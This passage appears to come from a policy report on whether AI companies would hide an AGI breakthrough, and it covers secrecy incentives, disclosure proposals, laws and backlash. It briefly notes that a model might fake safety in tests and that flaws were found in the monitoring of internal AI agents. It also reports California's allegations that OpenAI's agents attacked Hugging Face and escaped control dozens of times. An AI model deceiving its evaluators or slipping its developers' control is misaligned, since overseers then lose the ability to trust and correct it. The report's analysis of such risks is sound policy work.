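| Data centres and power use | That a company has enough computing for a powerful system | Often before the system exists |
| Chip purchases | That a company plans to do more computing | Often before the system exists |
| Unexplained results or profits | Some of what the system can do | Weeks for a scientific result, months for profits |
| An accident | That the system exists, and some of its abilities | Days or weeks |
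| Staff who leave or report wrongdoing | Existence, capability or method, depending on the job | At any time |
| Espionage | Existence, capability and method, but only to the spies' government | Possibly within days |

A company would therefore struggle to hide that it was attempting something large. It might well hide for some months that it had succeeded.

### How long would a company keep quiet?

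In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a leading AI capability to the public about three to nine months after it first existed. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that gap while they used the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. He expected that only a few isolated teams, the company's leadership and its security staff would know what the latest systems could do.

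He gave three motives. The leaders would worry that competitors would race harder to catch up, and they would fear the public backlash and general chaos that might follow an announcement. They might also fear that opponents at home or abroad would get the project shut down or slowed. Bostrom had argued in 2017 that openness about capabilities would help a government see exactly when and where to step in if it wanted to take control of a leading project.

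Kokotajlo nevertheless expects the leaders to tell the White House, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower could be alarmed enough to close it. A president who already supported the project would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo says he would be wrong about secrecy if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, since nobody could do that training in secret.

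The best test of the forecast so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because the company gave dates. It announced the model six weeks after its staff began using an early version, about half the minimum gap Kokotajlo forecast. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic published detailed test results and reported a large jump in hacking ability before releasing the model. Anthropic also said that staff who used the model had become about four times as productive on average, the kind of fact Kokotajlo expected companies to hide.

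The gap may have been longer than six weeks, since some of the model's abilities probably appeared during training, before the staff had general use of it. Anthropic may also have wanted to wait longer than it did, since news of the model leaked after a month.

OpenAI announced its mathematics Olympiad result even sooner, in July 2025, the same month as the contest. But it did not plan to sell a similar model for months. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos 15 weeks after its staff began using an early version. Three to nine months therefore seems a better estimate of the delay before release than of the delay before an announcement.

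These cases are biased towards openness because they can't include a model that a company has successfully hidden. Outsiders also can't calculate the gap for the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly held in November 2026 without knowing when those models first worked. Nobody has yet tested the important part of the forecast, which is that leaders will hide more once AI can automate their research.

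### Would secrecy leave more time for safety?

Bostrom's 2017 paper gives the main argument that openness would intensify the race to build advanced AI. If every developer can use the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will reach the most advanced AI at about the same time. That makes it harder for the leader to pause for safety work, some of which may have to wait until the system is nearly finished.

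A close race also discourages precautions that make a system worse at its job. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead of its rivals could accept that slowdown for a while. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Kokotajlo used to agree that openness was dangerous for this reason. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not the leader announces its progress, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. On this view, a real slowdown requires an international agreement, and hiding AGI from the public gains the leader very little time.

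His argument is weaker for rivals in the same country. American companies probably don't spy on one another as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the atomic bomb project, so they would learn more from an announcement. It could show them which line of research worked and help them persuade investors to fund that research. If outside researchers could use the model, some of its answers might also end up in a competitor's training data.

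Whether disclosure would harm safety depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a company needs four months of safety work and is five months ahead. If disclosure shortens its lead by two months, it no longer has time to finish. A company eight months ahead would still have time, and a company three months ahead wouldn't have had enough even in secret. But disclosure could also allow outside researchers to help, and if they cut the work from four months to three, the company that began five months ahead could finish just in time.

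A longer lead makes AI safer only if the company uses the extra time for safety. Kokotajlo expects it to build more powerful systems instead, and if the project were secret, outsiders couldn't tell which it was doing. But a company with close rivals might have even less reason to slow down. So the effect of secrecy on racing is uncertain, and it probably differs between companies.

### Who would judge the risks?

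Kokotajlo also objects that secrecy would leave safety decisions to very few people, regardless of how hard rivals race. He expects a secret project to have only a few dozen people responsible for making the latest systems trustworthy and checking whether they are. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues settled the question with calculations. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments about AGI to rely more on speculation.

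The system might behave well in every test because it was safe, or because it was pretending to be. A redesign might let the staff read its reasoning more reliably, but it would take a lot of time and money. People who had already approved the system would have a motive to believe it was safe.

Bostrom also saw this advantage of openness. Developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because capability tests give clearer feedback. Outside opinions should therefore help safety more than performance. Some practical evidence supports this. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

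Secrecy could also concentrate power. If AGI worked exactly as its developers intended, the small group in charge could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders might abuse their position in smaller ways, such as by asking the AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made. He once thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expects the situation to tempt them too.

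Bostrom thinks openness would generally make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. But if everyone shared their research and computing power was plentiful, a small group could still win by adding one last idea to what others had published. He also thinks a world with many independent AI powers might struggle to agree on how to handle dangerous technologies, such as engineered germs that are cheap to make and hard to defend against.

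The two men disagree less about what to publish than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom's case against openness mainly concerns code and scientific methods. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good and openness about capabilities had mixed effects. Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to give away their weights, which terrorists could use. In his post for AI Futures Project, he proposes that a company whose AI passes an agreed score on certain tests should

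- publish its best internal results on all the important measures of capability;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally;
- publish a "safety case", a document that explains why it believes its AI isn't endangering the public, and let its own staff criticise it openly.

Charnock and colleagues propose more limited disclosure. They accept that competitors might speed up their own automated research if they learned that a company had moved much of its computing to internal use. The company could therefore publish a general summary and give the exact figures to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. It could also tell regulators about a new family of models first and the public a little later.

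This would address much of the worry about domestic competitors. It would do less to address the worry about power if the officials receiving the reports already belonged to the small group running the project. Reports to several independent bodies, such as a state regulator and a legislative committee, would be harder for one group to suppress.

### What the law requires for internal models

Most AI laws apply mainly when a company releases a product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found very little public information about how companies use AI internally. It argued that some existing rules could in theory cover such use, but other experts had warned of a legal loophole.

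California and New York have since passed laws that mention internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws with the European Union's rules. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade their control. They must review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

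New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules but gives developers only 72 hours to file an ordinary report, and it requires large developers to register with the state. Developers must state in their incident reports whether internal use was involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

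The European Union's AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes internal AI systems, though the exact limits are untested. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think a company couldn't use that exemption for AI that speeds up the development of its commercial models. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model.

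All these laws leave gaps that a company with a secret breakthrough could use. Neither state defines "extensively". A company could assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. If the company judged each change minor, it might not have to report any of them separately, even if together they made the model far more capable. Europe requires the most detailed reports only when a company puts a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

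Regulators also have no independent way to discover an internal model, and the summaries they receive from companies omit the underlying test data. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators often need to know about a system before they can demand information about it.

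Even a company that obeyed the rules could keep a breakthrough from the public. If it began using a new system just after filing a quarterly summary, it might not tell California about the system's risks for another three months, twice as long as Anthropic took to announce Mythos Preview. The summary it then filed would still be confidential.

### Would the law protect an employee who spoke out?

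Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the demand. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the law would have given him little help. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the most serious risks from AI aren't illegal.

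SB 53 goes further, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it also protects safety warnings only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who revealed only that the company had built AGI would probably not be protected, because having AGI is neither a crime nor, by itself, a catastrophe.

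New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. But Sayidali and colleagues note that the state, unlike most, already has a general whistleblower law that covers more than reports of illegal conduct, so an employee there might still have some protection.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who work for AI companies if they report a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to the public's health or safety. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules, but also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was still awaiting a vote in August.

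A law also has to make retaliation provable. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the two were unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues think this uncertainty alone could discourage other employees from speaking up.

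### What Congress is considering

By late November 2026, Congress hadn't settled on a federal law about internal models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But Kwon and Casper found that its main penalty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company could use a model internally for years without facing that penalty.

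In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft included whistleblower protections, incident reporting, and a three-year limit on state AI laws. It would also have required large developers to publish their procedures for deciding when to use a model internally, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

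Trahan's next proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government more power over hidden systems. According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to check their safety measures and give them access to unredacted records at any time.

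The July version dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, called the best-designed part of that draft. It would also stop states from imposing their own new safety reporting and audit duties, and the summary lists the California and New York laws among its targets. Trahan issued an updated summary on 19 November, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service.

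*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. They had not published a text. A power over releases alone would do nothing about a company that never planned to release its model, and might even encourage a company to keep a dangerous model for itself.

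The revenue thresholds in the House proposals create another gap. In the July summary of the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI. The June draft set the revenue threshold at $500 million. A company funded by investors, with almost no sales, could therefore avoid reporting the risks of its internal models, although it would find a breakthrough harder to hide without sales to explain why it needed its chips. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the company's work in an emergency, but only after finding out about it.

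## How does political backlash change the choice to hide?

A company may keep a breakthrough secret to avoid a backlash from voters, workers, legislators or foreign governments, who might try to restrict, tax, seize or shut down its work. But if outsiders discover the secret, the concealment may make them angrier than an announcement would have. Fear of backlash can therefore be a reason either to hide a breakthrough or to disclose it early.

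### Hiding from a backlash, or making it worse

In an essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo names fear of a backlash as a motive for secrecy. He compares a secret AGI project to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He adds that a company's publicity staff and lawyers would want to use a secret AGI against its critics, so the company might be better able to fight a later backlash.

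If this motive is stronger than the fear of being caught, we should expect companies to disclose less as the public turns against AI, especially about the abilities that would frighten people most. If the fear of being caught is stronger, we should expect them to announce powerful systems early and report accidents before a journalist or prosecutor reveals them.

Suppose that announcing a system would cost a company $3 billion in taxes, restrictions and lost sales, and that being caught hiding it would cost $9 billion. Suppose also that if the secret held for six months, the company would be so well established that a backlash would cost it nothing. Counting only the backlash, hiding has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery within those six months is below one in three.

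At the leak rate assumed earlier, 0.1% per person per month, discovery is almost certain if 1,000 people know the secret, and hiding costs nearly $9 billion on average. If only 50 people know, the chance of discovery is about 26% and the average cost is about $2.3 billion, so hiding is slightly cheaper than announcing.

The result also depends on how much worse it is to be caught. Kokotajlo wants chief executives to state publicly that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Breaking that promise would probably make the backlash worse. If this raised the cost of discovery from $9 billion to $15 billion, even the company where 50 people know about the breakthrough would do better to announce it.

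### The backlash in the United States

Most Americans already want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. But 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither has gained much from this.

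About eight in ten respondents said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A company that justified secrecy by pointing to Chinese rivals would therefore appeal to one of the public's lower priorities.

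Local opposition to data centres has had the most practical effect so far. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, calls the first quarter of 2026 the worst on record for developers (*Q1 2026*, 2026). Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the project's second-quarter figures, and Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports a third-quarter count by the climate company Relae.

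| Quarter of 2026 | Projects affected | Planned investment | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Second | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Third | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

Disruption fell by almost half between the first and second quarters. The third-quarter figures leave out delays, so they don't show a further fall. Sixteen projects were cancelled that quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of them and developers withdrew the other five.

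*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the November elections. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. In NBC News's exit poll, 76% of respondents opposed building a new data centre near where they lived, and 56% said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress, though the issue may not have changed their vote.

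Democrats who had campaigned against the data-centre expansion won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants to halt new data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. In September, her defeated opponent, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. A 6,400-megawatt complex meant mostly for Anthropic is under construction in Texas. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

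Restrictions on that scale could affect economic dominance as well as local politics. In the RAND model, a leader without enough hardware learns less from wide use of its AI, and its early lead may fade. By supporting such restrictions, American voters could therefore slow the American lead, which a foreign rival would also want to do.

A company can't avoid this opposition by hiding its models, because its data centers are still visible. Secrecy may even increase the opposition. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's view that openness, or the lack of it, matters increasingly to the communities involved.

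### Jobs, accidents and money

People oppose AI for different reasons. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job, and could picture driverless trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. A company that uses a system only for its own research puts few outsiders out of work, so hiding the system postpones anger over job losses until release. An early announcement would give workers and governments time to prepare, but it wouldn't by itself replace lost income. Leicht favours the Danish approach, which lets employers dismiss workers easily while the state pays generous temporary benefits and retrains them.

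Anger at accidents is different because part of the remedy is finding out what happened. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in late September he demanded records from the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

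The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control when it did not. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

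The suit somewhat supports the view that concealment makes a backlash worse, since the alleged stonewalling became a separate accusation. But California might well have sued over the attack anyway. Openness also carries a risk, because a company's published worries may become evidence against it. The state's lawyers point out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps them argue that the company should have foreseen this one.

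Some voters object mainly to who gets the money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed that the same people were closing their schools and giving billions to data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters also worried about their electricity bills.

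These voters want lower bills or a share of the proceeds. Announcing a breakthrough would give them neither, and might make them angrier by showing how much the company stood to earn. Of the three grievances, this one probably gives a company the most reason to understate what it has, while anger at accidents gives it the most reason to be open.

### The Luddites

The Luddites, who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, also had several grievances. The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. This type of machine was two centuries old, and the knitters objected less to it than to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings with untrained, low-paid workers. In 1812 the protests spread to Yorkshire, where machines could replace the croppers, who were skilled at trimming the surface of woollen cloth.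 In Lancashire and Cheshire, handloom weavers and others attacked power looms. War had also closed export markets, and bread was expensive.

The government mostly sided with the owners. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

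The protests did little to slow the spread of machines. Knitters destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 25,000 frames in the Midlands, and some employers raised wages for a while. By one contemporary count, the number of mechanical shearing frames in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820. But some owners gave way locally. After Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved the business to Devon.

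The mill owners could hardly hide their machines, because their workers and neighbours knew where they were, so they relied on soldiers. That protection is the main reason not to assume that today's opponents of AI will fail as the Luddites did. The people of Piqua could also remove officials who disagreed with them, while most Luddites couldn't vote. Heathcoat's move may be the better guide, because a company that can't build in Ohio may build in another state or country.

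### What can other countries do?

Leicht argues that the 193 countries without a leading AI developer are less protected than American workers, who can vote out a government that has the power to tax or even seize the companies. AI would still disrupt those countries' economies, since their exporters would have to compete with firms that used it. But most of the tax revenue would go to the United States, and American customers might get the best models first. Leicht points out that when Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos, none was outside the United States, and that the US government intervened when the company wanted to add more. Leicht fears that these countries could end up on a "permanent periphery", richer than today but with little influence.

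This argument depends on the best models keeping a decisive advantage over those a few months behind. Without that advantage, a country refused access to an American model can use a Chinese open-weight one. If the advantage lasts, the excluded country's government has several ways to retaliate.

| Measure | Effect on the leader | Cost to the countries that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on goods made with AI | Fewer exports | Higher prices for buyers |
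| Bans on foreign AI in government purchasing | Fewer customers | Worse or more expensive public services |
| Taxes on digital services | Lower profits | Dearer AI if suppliers pass on the tax, and possible American retaliation |
| Withholding chips or chip-making machines | Slower growth in computing | Lost exports, and a stronger incentive for the leader to find substitutes |
| A shared project to build a leading model | A new competitor | About $500 billion over four years, by Leicht's estimate |

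Leicht thinks that shutting out American AI would mainly hurt the countries that did it. Large parts of Europe and East Asia already have government purchasing rules that favour domestic models. If these rules spread to private firms, the firms would pay more for worse AI, their goods would become uncompetitive, and they would need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later rejoined world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than their competitors. Ageing European economies, by contrast, would be trying to catch up with a leader that was accelerating.

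How much a ban hurts each side also depends on who profits from the AI. Take the earlier example of a German factory that gains €200 million a year from AI that costs its supplier €10 million to run. If a monopolist charges €190 million, a ban costs the supplier €180 million in profit and the factory only €10 million. If competition has cut the price to €20 million, the ban costs the supplier €10 million and the factory €180 million. A ban is therefore a better threat against a dominant leader than against one of several competing companies. In either case, the factory could lose more if foreign rivals used the AI to undercut it.

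A digital tax works in a similar way. A monopolist already charging nearly as much as customers will pay has to absorb most of the tax, while competing suppliers with thin profits have to pass it on. But small countries may struggle to keep such a tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Withholding inputs is the measure most likely to restrain a leader. Advanced AI chips depend on ASML's machines in the Netherlands, memory from South Korea and factories in Taiwan. Losing any of these would slow the leader's hardware purchases within months, and replacing them could take many years. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection, so each would take a serious risk by withholding supplies. They would be more likely to succeed if they acted together.

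Unless its members could make their own chips, a shared project would also need American ones, which the US government could refuse to export. It would have to find customers or rely on taxpayers indefinitely. Leicht thinks such a project probably won't happen.

Governments can tax or ban only the AI that a company sells, so a system used in secret escapes both. But a shortage of chips would slow a secret project as much as a public one. A company that feared losing its chip supply would have reason to hide a breakthrough from foreign governments at least until the chips arrived.

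Leicht would rather these countries bargain than retaliate. They could offer American companies sites, electricity and political tolerance for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. The November votes made that offer more valuable, since American companies may soon have fewer places to build at home. Such a deal would also encourage some disclosure, because a government would want to know what it was getting access to.

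### Why do companies advertise what frightens people?

OpenAI kept publishing results in 2026 despite the backlash, which suggests that backlash doesn't simply make companies secretive. It published its 722 mathematics manuscripts four weeks before the elections, and released its figures on automated research two weeks after the elections and two days after California sued. AI executives also warn the public about their own products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Ortutay and Sanders report that by autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

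AI companies may warn that AI will replace office workers to attract investors, because the companies could then collect much of what employers now spend on salaries. If this were the main reason, the boldest claims would probably come shortly before a company sold shares.

Lobbying is another reason to disclose a breakthrough. A company that warns legislators early may get to help write the rules, and it would tend to support those that suited it and oppose the rest. A large company can also afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one.

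Executives may also mean what they say. Warnings are easy to make, so the best evidence of sincerity is a decision that goes against the company's commercial interest, such as OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's delay in training a model. An executive can also be sincere about the danger while knowing that the warning will please investors.

Fear of a backlash may make companies more secretive about failures than about abilities. An impressive result attracts customers and staff as well as critics, while a list of accidents attracts mostly critics. OpenAI announced its mathematical results, but the state of California says it had to press the company for information about its losses of control.

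This pattern might not hold for AGI. None of the abilities companies have announced so far has made a shutdown likely. A system that could replace most office workers, or all of a company's own researchers, might make one likely, and the company would then have much more to lose by announcing it. Nobody outside the companies can know whether they have already hidden such a system.

### Would sharing the gains help?

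A company that expected the public to welcome its breakthrough would have less reason to hide it. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. Suppose a company promised 20% of any annual profit above $1 trillion (a little under 1% of world output). If it made $2 trillion in profit, it would pay out $200 billion, or about $24 per person worldwide.

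The promise would cost nothing today, since even Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest reported quarter. Companies could therefore sign it easily, but the public would have little reason to trust them, because they would be far more powerful by the time they had to pay. Legislators could make the promise more credible by writing it into law.

Sharing would weaken the motive to hide but not remove it. In the earlier example, the company where 50 people knew about the system saved about $0.7 billion by hiding it. If sharing cut the cost of a backlash by two-thirds, whether the company announced the system or outsiders discovered it, the saving would fall to about $0.2 billion, which income from open sales could more easily exceed.

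A company that owes a share of its profits also has a new reason to understate them. The clause could counter this by penalizing concealment, for instance by doubling the share the company owes from 20% to 40% if it hid an AGI for more than 90 days. With profits of $2 trillion, the company would owe another $400 billion a year.

Money would help most with anger about concentrated wealth, and it could support people who lost their jobs. It wouldn't satisfy people who want AI kept under human control, who would still need evidence that the system was safe. It could also reach people abroad whom American taxes would not help. If the payments went to every country, governments on Leicht's periphery would risk losing the money by cutting off the leader's chip supply.
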